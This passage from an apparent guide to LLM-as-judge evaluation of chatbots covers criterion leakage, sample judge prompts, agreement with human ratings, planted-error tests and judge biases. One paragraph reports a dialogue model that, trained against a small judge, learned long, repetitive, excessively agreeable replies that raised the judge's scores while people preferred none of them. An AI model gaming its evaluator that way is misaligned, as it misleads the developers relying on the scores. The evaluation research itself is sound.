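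A judge's verdict on one criterion can also change when the prompt includes others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference* compares the verdicts a judge gives when it considers each criterion alone with those it gives when it considers them together. On a test with three skills, each scored from 1 to 5, the open model Qwen3-32B gave the same three scores both ways for only 41% of the answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with up to 32 yes/no criteria each, all the verdicts matched in 36% of cases. Chance in the model's output can't explain this, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time. Changing only the order of the criteria sometimes reversed a verdict.

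Other recent work also favours separate calls. In Sunkavalli's essay study, giving each dimension its own call halved the halo between the sub-scores. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes judges that give similar scores to every dimension of a text even when some are clearly weaker. It found less of this in role-play tasks, where the judge assessed each dimension independently. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of judging with detailed criteria, each added criterion creates new ways for the criteria to interfere with each other.

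Asking each question in a separate call keeps the other questions from affecting a verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong. GPT-3.5 took 2.80 points off for a false fact even when it was asked only about fluency. The prompt also has to specify what the judge should ignore.

### A fluency prompt with exclusions

Anand and colleagues wrote such a prompt to compare continuations of essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, stories and opinion pieces. They defined fluency as whether a text is grammatical, coherent and natural to read. They told the judge to disregard a long list of other qualities, including relevance, factual accuracy, helpfulness, specificity, length and formality. For doubtful cases, they added that "a factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly", that dense technical prose can be fully fluent, and that a text shouldn't lose points merely because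 it stops abruptly.

The scale measures how much the faults hinder a reader, not how many there are. A text with a few slips that a reader can ignore gets a 4, and a 3 requires problems that make the reader slow down, reread or lose track of the meaning.

The exclusions may not be enough. In the 2024 experiment, explicitly instructing the judge to rely only on the stated criterion helped only slightly and inconsistently. The researchers also had the judge list the relevant errors before scoring, check its own evaluation, or read the definitions of the other criteria. None of these worked reliably. Newer models generally follow instructions better, but a developer can test whether the exclusions work by changing one fact in each of 30 well-written replies and comparing the fluency scores before and after. If the exclusions work, the scores should hardly change.

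Another option is to withhold the dialogue from the fluency judge. The judge then can't mark down the roast-chicken reply for contradicting the user, but it also can't detect when a reply repeats an earlier one or switches to the wrong language. Anand and colleagues did give their judge the user's prompt.

A short fluency prompt along these lines, with a scale adapted from theirs, could read:

> Rate how well the chatbot reply below is written. Consider grammar, word choice, repetition and how easily it reads. Ignore whether it is true, relevant, specific or helpful. A false or generic reply can still get a 5. Score 5 if nothing makes a reader pause, 4 if there are slips that don't slow reading, 3 if a reader has to slow down or reread in places, 2 if reading takes effort throughout, and 1 if the reply is barely readable. Return JSON with a one-sentence "reason", then a whole-number "score".

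The judge of sensibleness needs the whole conversation:

> You check whether a chatbot's last reply makes sense where it stands. Read the conversation and the reply. Answer "no" if the reply contradicts something said earlier, ignores the user's last message, or is confusing. Otherwise answer "yes". Ignore grammar and style, and don't penalise a reply for being general. Don't check facts about the outside world. Return JSON with a one-sentence "reason", then a "sensible" field containing yes or no.

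The one for specificity has to keep a vague reply apart from a wrong one:

> You check whether a chatbot's last reply is specific to this conversation. Answer "yes" if the reply uses or responds to details that few other conversations would share. Answer "no" if it would fit many other conversations equally well. Ignore whether the reply is correct, sensible or well written. Return JSON with a one-sentence "reason" field, then a "specific" field containing "yes" or "no".

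These prompts have the judge score sensibleness and specificity separately, but the developer can still apply Meena's rule afterwards by counting a reply as specific only if it is also sensible. A judge that follows Meena's rule never records whether a senseless reply was specific, so the developer can't recover separate scores from its results.

The four invented replies about the vegetarian sister make a quick first check. With these prompts, the roast-chicken reply should get a 5 for fluency, a no for sensibleness and a yes for specificity. A fluency score of 3 would suggest leakage.

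### Temperature, repeated calls, explanations and examples

Most developers who call a judge once for each verdict set its temperature to 0. Lin and Chen's results support this, because the scores of Anthropic's Claude model followed human ratings less closely when they added randomness to its choice of tokens. A temperature of 0 reduces variation but doesn't remove all of it. Mendonça and colleagues found that ChatGPT's scores still differed very slightly across three runs at that setting. Some models don't let developers choose the temperature. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* runs all its judges at 0 except Luna, whose temperature is fixed at 1.

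A higher temperature can be useful if the developer averages many calls. In a preliminary test on news summaries, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* found that GPT-3.5's scores agreed better with human ratings at temperature 1, averaged over 20 samples, than at 0. This doesn't contradict Lin and Chen, who made one call per reply. Repeated calls at temperature 0 return almost the same score each time, while those at 1 show the spread of the judge's scores, which G-Eval uses.

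Averaging repeated scores reduces only random error. In Sunkavalli's study, a judge's scores were largely reproducible after one or two calls per essay, but further calls did not bring them up to human accuracy. If a judge always takes half a point off for informal wording, the average of 20 calls will still include that penalty.

Repeats also cost money. If two versions each give five replies to each of 300 dialogues, there are 3,000 replies to score. Scoring them with the three prompts above takes 9,000 calls, and running each call twenty times would take 180,000.

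A language model writes its answer from left to right, so its explanation can influence the score only if it comes first. The same preliminary test compared the two orders using GPT-3.5. The average correlation with human ratings over four qualities was 0.52 when the model analysed the text before scoring it, 0.45 when it explained the score afterwards, and 0.40 when it gave only a score. The correlations for fluency were closer together, at 0.41, 0.37 and 0.36. For this reason, Anand and colleagues' prompt fixes the order of the JSON fields so that the judge writes its assessments before its scores.

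An explanation doesn't combine well with G-Eval's weighting in a single call, because the score probabilities then depend on the particular analysis the judge has written, and another run might have produced a different one. The developer has to make several complete calls to see the spread. Explanations can also reveal leakage. If the reason for a low fluency score mentions a wrong fact, the judge has considered something other than fluency. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5's analyses contained such remarks about other qualities.

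A prompt can include worked examples, each with a text and its correct score, to show the judge how strict to be. GPT-3.5's average correlation fell from 0.52 with no examples to 0.37 with one and 0.49 with five, but for fluency, five examples raised it from 0.41 to 0.47. These figures come from one old model and one set of summaries, so they are a reason to test examples before adding them, and to be especially wary of using just one.

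The judge must use the same prompt to grade both versions of the chatbot. Sunkavalli paraphrased the grading instructions and checked whether the judges kept their order from strictest to most lenient. They largely did for the Portuguese essays, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the correlation for the English essays was only 0.56. Even a harmless-looking edit to the prompt can change the scores, so after any edit the developer should have the judge score the old chatbot's replies again.

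## How far judges agree with people

A judge can return the same score on every run and still be wrong, so a developer also needs to know whether people would have scored the replies similarly. The usual check is to compare the judge's scores with people's ratings of a sample of the same replies.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose people and a judge score five replies for fluency from 1 to 5:

| Reply | People | Judge |
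|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.5 |
| B | 2 | 3.0 |
| C | 3 | 4.0 |
| D | 4 | 5.0 |
| E | 5 | 4.5 |

The judge is a full point more generous on average, but it puts the replies in nearly the same order. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how similar the two orders are:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of replies and d is the difference between a reply's two ranks. Here the judge swaps A with B and D with E, so four replies are one place off and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Pearson's correlation, r, uses the scores themselves instead of the ranks. Neither measure detects the judge's generosity, which does no harm in a regression test if the judge is equally generous to both versions.

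Correlation is less useful for yes/no labels, where two raters who approve of nearly everything will mostly agree by luck. Suppose people call 90 of 100 replies fluent and the judge also passes 90. They agree on 82 fluent replies and 2 faulty ones, or 84% of the total. But two raters who each passed 90% of replies at random would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa counts only the agreement beyond chance:

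κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same counts give two rates that are easier to interpret. This judge passes 82 of the 90 fluent replies, a true-acceptance rate of 91%, and 8 of the 10 faulty ones, a false-acceptance rate of 80%. For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement more heavily than a one-point disagreement.

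People disagree with each other too, so the usual standard for a judge is how well the human raters agree among themselves. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.5, a judge that correlates at 0.5 with each of them is doing about as well as a third person would. A judge will usually correlate better with the average of several raters than with an individual rater, because the average is less noisy, so its correlation with the average should not be compared with the correlation between two individuals.

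A judge that scores single replies poorly can still rank whole chatbots well. Suppose one chatbot's replies are all 0.3 points better than another's, and the judge's error on each reply has a standard deviation of 1 point. Given one reply from each, the judge would score the better one higher only about 58% of the time. Over 300 replies from each chatbot, the random errors would nearly cancel, and the better chatbot would have the higher average more than 99.9% of the time. The ranking is this reliable only if the errors don't favour one of the chatbots.

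### Early judges and outdated dialogues

Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) compared 30 language models as judges of dialogue in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, and also tested GPT-4 on the part of their data that people had rated. GPT-4's scores for single replies correlated with human ratings at 0.70 for relevance and 0.56 for understandability, but only 0.34 for specificity, compared with 0.41 for GPT-3.5.

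Only one of the study's six collections of rated replies had human ratings for specificity, and it contained 375 replies. The researchers used GPT-4 to supply the missing ratings for the other five. On the combined data, GPT-3.5's correlation with the ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58, but the higher figure partly measures how well two OpenAI models agree.

Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024) found in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* that the standard collections for testing judges consisted largely of replies from chatbots that newer models had far surpassed. In one example, a user chatting with clients online is asked what kind of service they provide. Mitsuku, an older chatbot from Meena's tests, answers "Is there only one?" GPT-4 gave this reply 5 for fluency and 2 for relevance. Replies from Claude 3 and Llama 3 got 5 for both. A judge can do well on such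 a collection by spotting irrelevant replies that a current chatbot would rarely write.

Mendonça's team then had three experts rate 100 dialogues from SODA, a collection that GPT-3.5 generated. The experts found no fluency faults, so their ratings did not vary and no correlation for fluency can be calculated. The judges agreed with the experts on fluency in 97% to 100% of cases, but a program that automatically passed every dialogue would have agreed in 100%.

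Coherence was harder for GPT-4 to judge. Its verdicts correlated with the experts' at only 0.17 to 0.25, depending on the prompt. Each expert's ratings correlated with the group's average at about 0.70, which is somewhat inflated because the average included that expert's own ratings. Most of the dialogues were coherent, so the judges had few faults to find.

In a later, larger study, *SODA-EVAL*, the same three researchers (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) had GPT-4 label the faults in more than 120,000 replies from 10,000 SODA dialogues. They had first examined 100 dialogues and found one small typo, but coherence problems in 14% of replies. An earlier analysis of chatbots from before 2022 had found coherence problems in 15% of replies and irrelevance in 48%. By this comparison, irrelevance had almost vanished, but contradictions were about as common as before.

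People who checked a sample of GPT-4's labels accepted 86% of them, although the checkers' agreement with each other was low (kappa 0.36). On overall quality, GPT-4's scores correlated with the average of five annotators at 0.73, close to the 0.75 for a typical annotator. The annotators then saw the list of faults GPT-4 had found and could revise their ratings. Most revisions were downward, and GPT-4's correlation with the average rose to 0.82. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4 had found real faults that the annotators overlooked or the annotators had deferred to it. A developer who wants an independent check should collect the human ratings before showing the annotators the judge's output.

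### Results from 2026

Newer studies use newer models, but their results range from almost no agreement to fairly strong agreement. *SocialPersona* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlation for fluency. It tested whether chatbots can tailor recommendations to a person's social-media posts, and three annotators and two judges scored the replies from 0 to 5. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues, 2026) studied practice consultations for French medical students, some recorded and some generated by language models.

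Two other studies rated whole dialogues for coherence and naturalness. In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated sessions of motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two experts with clinical psychology backgrounds rated the sessions. In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) had programming assistants fix software by talking to a simulated user.

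In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) collected ratings of the overall quality of replies from chatbots with an assigned personality. In earlier work on everyday dialogues, Gandhi and colleagues checked the scores a judge gave for how well a reply matched the intention and style of what a person actually said next.

| Study | Judge | Sample | Quality | Agreement with people |
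|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SocialPersona* | GPT-5.5 | 30 replies | Fluency | ρ = 0.76 |
| Bonzi and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 12 dialogues | Fluency | ρ = 0.45 |
| | | | Coherence | ρ = 0.45 |
| | | | Naturalness | ρ = 0.09 |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-5-Nano | 120 dialogues | Coherence | r = 0.10 |
| | | | Naturalness | r = 0.01 |
| King and Flanigan | Gemma 4 31B | 360 dialogues | Coherence | weighted κ = 0.51 |
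| | | | Naturalness | weighted κ = 0.70 |
| Zhang and Traum | o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | 20 dialogues, 3 replies each | Overall quality | r = 0.29 to 0.54 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 samples | Intention | 0.34 |
| | | | Style | 0.35 |

Only the first two studies rated fluency by that name. In Zhang and Traum's study, averaged over the three sources of replies, each judge's ratings correlated with each person's at between 0.29 and 0.54. The paper describes these correlations as "very high", but they are too low for that description. The two people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.44, so the judges agreed with people about as well as the people agreed with each other, though neither agreement was strong.

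### How a ceiling lowers the correlation

A judge can be equally accurate in two studies and get very different correlations, because correlation also depends on how much the replies differ in quality. Treat each score as the reply's true quality plus a random error. The expected correlation between judge and people is then

r = V / √((V + H) × (V + J))

where V is the variance of true quality, H the variance of the human errors and J the variance of the judge's errors. Suppose people and judge both typically err by 0.4 points, so that H and J are 0.16:

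| Standard deviation of true quality | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 0.86 |
| 0.3 points | 0.36 |
| 0.1 points | 0.06 |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. When nearly all replies score close to the top of the scale, the judge's errors are larger than the real differences between replies, and the correlation drops sharply. Fluency scores are especially prone to this, as the near-perfect averages in the Korean chatbot study showed.

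*SocialPersona* sampled ten replies that GPT-5.5 had scored low overall, ten it had scored in the middle and ten it had scored high. This let the annotators see the full range of quality, but it probably also made the correlation higher than a random sample would have given. The programming dialogues also contained some gross failures, which raters can easily agree about. GPT-5 often failed to close a conversation properly or repeated parts of its hidden instructions to the user, and another model, Devstral, never replied to the user in 23% to 34% of its dialogues.

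A judge that correlates poorly with people on fluent replies may still catch a serious regression, because the regression would spread out the scores. A correlation of 0.76 on a deliberately mixed sample also doesn't show that the judge can detect a slight loss of readability. Developers learn more from a sample that contains the kind of decline they want the test to catch.

A ceiling can't explain all of the disagreement over the counselling dialogues, because the model judges also rated them as more natural than the experts did. GPT-5-Nano gave its own dialogues an average of 4.39 out of 5 for naturalness, and GLM-5, a judge from another developer, gave them 4.81. The experts gave a sample of GPT-5-Nano's dialogues an average of 3.20.

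### Small samples, loose definitions and unreliable labels

Some of these studies are too small to measure agreement precisely. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.76 from 30 replies runs from about 0.55 to 0.88. For the French fluency result, it runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the judge may have agreed with people very well or not at all. Bonzi and colleagues also report a Pearson correlation of 0.76 for coherence, but the rank correlation for the same 12 dialogues was 0.45. One or two unusual dialogues can produce a gap that large. The counselling result is more precise because it covers 120 dialogues. Its correlation of 0.01 has an interval of about −0.17 to 0.19, which rules out strong agreement in that sample.

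The studies also used "naturalness" for different qualities. King and Flanigan meant how easy an assistant is to understand and converse with, and they described each point on a three-point scale. Meng and colleagues meant conversational authenticity. Bonzi and colleagues meant how closely a dialogue resembles a real spoken conversation between two people. GPT-4o-mini gave recordings of real conversations 3.21 out of 5, lower than its averages for dialogues from three of the four language models, although by Bonzi and colleagues' definition the recordings should have scored well. They were imperfect examples of real conversation, because the speakers were students playing roles and automatic transcription had added some errors. Even so, the scores evidently reflected something other than resemblance to speech.

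Concrete questions worked better in the same study. GPT-4o-mini also went through a checklist of what the student doctor should have done, such as asking about allergies. On 67 recorded dialogues, its checklist scores had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the human evaluators' scores. The correlation rose to 0.82 when the researchers counted only consultations that involved a patient and no documents to analyse. Splitting fluency into smaller questions might help in the same way, because "Does any sentence need a second reading?" leaves less to interpretation than "Is this natural?"

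In the French study, the human labels were unreliable. Two people without medical training rated each dialogue, and the researchers measured their consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters match perfectly. It was 0.13 for naturalness, −0.04 for coherence and −0.13 for fluency. A value around zero means two ratings of the same dialogue were no more alike than ratings of different dialogues. No judge could agree reliably with labels like that, so we can't tell from this study whether GPT-4o-mini was at fault.

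Even moderate noise in the human labels limits how closely a judge's scores can correlate with them. In the formula above, a perfect judge (J = 0) has a correlation of only 0.71 if human errors vary as much as true quality does (H = V). A developer can reduce the noise by averaging several people's ratings of each reply.

A recent contest shows some less obvious ways that labels can go wrong. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a challenge to predict human ratings of dialogues with models of fewer than 13 billion parameters. Each dialogue had only one annotator. Several qualities in the training data were nominally rated from 0 to 100, but most scores lay between 6 and 10, which suggests that many annotators were using a ten-point scale. In the test data, those qualities were rated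 from 1 to 10. Prompted language models reached only modest correlations with the human ratings. Models trained on the ratings did well on some qualities in validation but worse on the test set. It is difficult to tell how much of this was due to the models rather than the labels.

Judges sometimes match human ratings poorly even when those ratings are reliable. The experts who rated the counselling dialogues agreed well on whether the therapist had followed the method, with a kappa of 0.79, but GPT-5-Nano's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.11 and GLM-5's at 0.17. Both judges did better on whether the session made progress, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.54. Meng and colleagues suggest using judges to screen dialogues for progress and depth, and people to assess naturalness and empathy.

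### Checking one judge against another

Because human ratings are expensive, researchers may check a cheap judge against a better model instead of against people. Gandhi and colleagues did this when they needed a judge to train a small dialogue model. Claude Opus 4.5's scores had a correlation above 0.5 with people's scores on two qualities: whether a reply meant the same as the real one, and whether it contained the same information. Claude was too expensive to use throughout training, so they chose the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores on those qualities had a correlation above 0.5 with Claude's.

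Two such correlations guarantee very little about the third. If the small judge's scores correlate with the large judge's at 0.5, and the large judge's scores correlate with people's at 0.5, the correlation between the small judge's scores and people's could mathematically be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. It would probably be positive in practice, but confirming that requires human ratings.

During training, the small judge's scores rose steadily while the dialogue model learned to write long, repetitive and excessively agreeable replies. In a blind test on 100 dialogues, people compared the model's replies with what a person had really said. The model's win rate was zero, down from 36.5% before training. Training is a harsher test of a judge than routine scoring because it pushes the model towards replies that the judge overrates. But a developer who keeps revising a chatbot until its judge scores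 improve is doing the same thing more slowly.

### Ranking chatbots

The programming study is the best evidence that moderate agreement on single dialogues can be enough to rank systems. King and Flanigan tested four language models, each with three ways of organising the assistant, which makes 12 systems and 66 pairs. Human ratings of naturalness differed significantly for 42 of these pairs, and the judge put all 42 in the same order as people did. Ratings of coherence differed significantly for 51 pairs, and the judge matched people on 43 of them (84%), although its kappa was only 0.51.

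However, this calculation leaves out the pairs that people could not clearly separate, 24 for naturalness and 15 for coherence. Two versions of the same chatbot will often be that hard to separate. The result supports using the judge to find large differences between chatbots, but it doesn't show how small a difference the judge can detect.

Zhang and Traum's results show a similar pattern on a smaller scale, in which the large difference gave the clear result. Both the people and the judges rated replies written by humans highest, with averages of 3.85 and 4.08 out of 5 respectively. Both ranked a simple chatbot second, ahead of a more elaborate one that looked up stories to enrich its personality, but the gap between the chatbots was too small to be statistically significant.

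### Planted errors

A more direct test is to damage good replies, as in the 2024 experiment on leakage between criteria, and see whether the judge's scores fall. The developer can then control the size of the fault and does not have to wait for a fluent chatbot to make enough mistakes.

Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues included such a test in their 2023 comparison. They counted an error as detected if the score for the affected quality fell by more than a set margin. Here are the rates for two of the judges, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5:

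| Damage to a reply | Quality scored | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced with a random reply | Relevance | 62% | 39% |
| Contradiction added | Relevance | 53% | 10% |
| Made dull | Specificity | 41% | 26% |
| Unnatural paraphrase | Understandability | 31% | 45% |
| Repetition added | Understandability | 13% | 14% |

These rates are low, and the figures for unnatural phrasing and repetition are the most relevant to fluency. GPT-3.5 had largely missed repetition in the leakage experiment too. The result for contradictions is harder to interpret. A reply can contradict the conversation and still be relevant to it, so GPT-3.5 may have been right to leave many of those scores unchanged. The test would have been fairer if the judges had scored sensibleness.

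A developer should not rely on correlation alone, because a judge can rank very good and very bad replies correctly and still miss a particular kind of fault. In the same comparison, GPT-3.5 had the highest average correlation with the reference ratings among the 30 models, but on single replies it detected 23% of the planted errors, while PaLM 2 detected 40%.

All of these judges are obsolete, and the rates probably understate what current models can do. A developer can easily repeat the test on a new judge, for example by taking 50 fluent replies and making a copy of each with a single fault, such as an ambiguous pronoun, a repeated phrase or a sentence so long that it needs a second reading. If the judge scores 45 of the 50 copies lower than the originals, its detection rate is 90%, give or take about 8 points. The developer should also test 50 harmless changes, such as replacing a word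 with an equally good synonym, because a judge that lowers its score after any edit would have a 100% detection rate on the damaged copies.

Invented faults may be easier to spot than the ones a chatbot produces. Past complaints from users are a good source of realistic examples. If users found an earlier version hard to read, the judge should at least distinguish that version's worst replies from clearer rewrites.

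### Languages other than English

Most of this evidence comes from English. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso found that the commonly used collections of rated dialogues were almost entirely in English. One contest added Chinese and Spanish, but much of its material for those languages was translated from English. *SocialPersona* began with posts in several languages but translated them all into English before testing any chatbot, so its 0.76 for fluency applies only to English.

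Translated dialogues are a poor test of fluency because they leave out mistakes specific to the target language. For example, a French reply can begin with the formal "vous" and switch to the familiar "tu" halfway through. A French reader will notice at once, even if every sentence is grammatical. An English original can't contain this mistake, so a translation will include it only by accident. Mendonça and colleagues mention formality, politeness, idioms and cultural references among the things that translated collections fail to capture.

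The French consultations are more suitable because they were originally in French, but 12 dialogues with inconsistent human ratings can't show whether the judge works well in French. The essay study described earlier also gives some reason to expect differences between languages, since rewording the instructions changed the judges' order of strictness much more for English essays than for Portuguese ones. A chatbot that serves users in five languages therefore needs rated replies in all five, preferably written by the chatbot in each language and rated by native speakers.

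## Biases that move a judge's scores

A judge can agree with people fairly well on average and still favour some replies for reasons unrelated to their quality. Bias here means a change in a judge's score without a change in the quality it rates. Suppose a reply gets a 4 for fluency as plain text and a 5 with bold type and bullet points added. If readers find both versions equally easy to read, the extra point is bias. GPT-3.5 was also biased in this sense when it lowered its fluency scores for texts with a false fact.

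A bias distorts a regression test when it affects the two versions of the chatbot differently. Judges differ greatly in harshness. In Sunkavalli's study of essay scoring, the judges' averages ranged from 30 points above the human marks to 189 below, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. This hardly matters if the same judge scores both versions. A preference for bullet points also cancels out if both versions use them equally often, but it raises the new version's score if that version uses more of them.

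### How to measure a bias

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested seven LLM judges for nine biases known from earlier research. Each judge chose the better of two answers, then chose again after a change that in most cases shouldn't affect the choice, such as swapping the answers' order. The prompt listed criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and told the judge to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names.

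Judges sometimes change their verdict even when they see the same prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted those changes:

excess = % of verdicts changed after the alteration − % changed after a plain repetition

Qwen3.8-27B changed 15% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places and 9% when nothing changed, which makes an excess of 6. These are some of the results:

| Alteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
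|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Worse answer padded | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Better answer padded | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Either answer rewritten in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Invented citation added to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Famous model named as author of the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |

Position bias has almost disappeared from newer judges, but tone and citations affect them at least as much as they affected older ones. These figures, like most of those below, come from judgements of overall quality, so the effects on fluency scores could be larger or smaller.

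### Position

Zheng and colleagues described position bias in the 2023 study that established GPT-4 as a judge. Researchers usually test for it by showing the judge each pair of replies in both orders and counting how often the verdict reverses. They can also show the judge the same reply twice, in which case any verdict except a tie must come from position.

Two tests for position bias can give different results. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used identical replies and found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) showed 21 judges real pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Identical replies are probably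 too easy a test, because a judge can call them a tie. Two different replies of similar quality are closer to what a regression test contains.

Repeating the same prompt does not reveal position bias either. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were among the most position-biased judges, yet their verdicts were over 95% consistent when the researchers reran the test.

The direction of position bias also varies between judges. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B leaned slightly towards the second reply, while Nemotron-3-Nano leaned strongly towards the first. When Nemotron compared two copies of the same reply, it called a tie only 42% of the time.

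Nobody knows exactly what causes position bias. Soumik thinks better instruction tuning has probably reduced it in newer models. But telling a model to ignore the order isn't always enough. Lukassen and colleagues gave that instruction to eight decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. All eight were still biased, with an excess of 8 to 24. Two of them were built on Qwen3.8-27B, whose own excess was 6.

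The standard correction for position bias is to ask the judge to compare the two responses in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. This stops position from deciding the winner, but it also discards information. Suppose the new version is slightly worse on 30 of 100 test dialogues and equal on the rest. If a tie counts as half a win, a perfect judge would give the new version a win rate of 35%. If half of the 30 verdicts reverse when the order changes, they become ties and the win rate rises to 42.5%, which makes the regression look half as large as it is.

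Soumik tested GPT-4o on pairs in which one answer was clearly better but the other was superficially appealing. Swapping the order of the answers lowered its agreement with the correct labels from 73% to 62%. A better prompt can reduce the number of reversals. On ordinary questions, Claude Sonnet 4 produced ties in 33% of cases with swapping alone, but in 13% when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on set criteria.

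Position bias doesn't cancel out between two versions if one always comes first. In a tournament Gondara and colleagues ran, the first reply on the list was always in the first position, and Nemotron chose it as the best of four in 67.5% of cases, when 25% would have been fair. Direct scoring avoids the problem. A developer who compares versions but can't run both orders should at least put the new one first in a random half of the dialogues.

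### Length

Early LLM judges often favoured longer answers. This bias is hard to test for because a longer answer may also be more complete. Soumik took 50 answers and had a model expand each to nearly three times its length without adding facts. The length score in this table is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. The last column shows the same calculation for markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold type and lists.

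| Judge | Preference for longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter one. Claude chose the short answers only six more times than the long ones, which is weak evidence on its own. As a control, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, which shows that they can recognise when extra length is useful.

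The five newer judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study went further than Claude in the same direction. They often preferred the worse answer once the better one contained redundant phrases, despite a prompt to disregard length. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because redundancy is a fault under the wider definition of fluency. A fluency judge should therefore lower the score for it, though a judge of factual accuracy should not.

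Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011. But their answers differed in content as well as length, so a judge could have reacted to padding in some pairs and to missing detail in others. The correlations show that length had little net effect across these answers, but not how a judge's scores would change if a chatbot started to pad its replies.

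Specificity is the criterion that judges could most easily confuse with length. Suppose the user with the vegetarian sister gets one of these replies:

- "Mushroom lasagne, since she had curry last week."
- "There are so many good options for a Saturday dinner! You could make something hearty or something light, and think about a starter, a side dish and a dessert. It depends on your budget, your tastes and how much time you have."

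The first reply is specific to this conversation. The second is five times as long and mentions many things, but it would suit almost anyone planning a dinner and doesn't account for the sister being vegetarian. A judge that takes length as a sign of detail may still call it specific. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind of shortcut. Judges' ratings of how verbose various models were correlated with raw length at 0.87, while human ratings of the same samples correlated with it at only 0.44.

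A developer can check a specificity judge by writing 30 pairs of replies, each with a short specific reply and a long generic one. If the judge passes many of the long replies, a new version of the chatbot could become wordier and vaguer while its specificity score rises.

Statistical methods can also correct for length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes two from 2024. One estimates how length affects the judge's preferences and removes that effect from the win rate, which brought a widely used ranking closer to human votes. The other compares answers of matched length. Both can overcorrect. If a new version's replies are longer because they include a useful cooking time, adjusting for length may remove some of the credit the new version deserves.

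Length bias cancels out when both versions of a chatbot write replies of equal length. When the new version writes more, the result depends on the judge. Llama 3.3 might score it higher than the old version and a newer Claude model might score it lower, even if the added words make no difference to readers. Each version's average word count should therefore appear next to the scores.

### The judge's own text and its relatives'

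A judge may also favour text that it or a related model wrote. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that win rates alone can't show this bias, since a judge may often choose its own answers because they are better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated them by keeping the text fixed and changing the judge. The study used four families of open models. No judge saw its own answers, but it did see answers from other models in its family. The table shows how often judges preferred each family's text, counting a tie as half a win.

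| Text from | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family's text received more support from its own judge than the other judges' ratings would predict, by 3.4 points for Llama and up to 8.4 for Gemma. Raw support rates can exaggerate or hide this bias. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's text 62% support and other families' text 46% on average, but much of that gap was due to quality, because the other judges also rated Qwen's text highly. The Yi judge supported Yi's text no more than other families' text, but this still favored Yi, because the other judges rated Yi's text as weak.

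Awuni and colleagues checked whether the related judges were simply better at recognising quality, which could have explained the result. Two people labelled pairs without knowing which models had written them, and adding those labels to the statistical model did not shrink the family effect. The two people agreed on only two thirds of the pairs, so this doesn't rule out small differences in quality.

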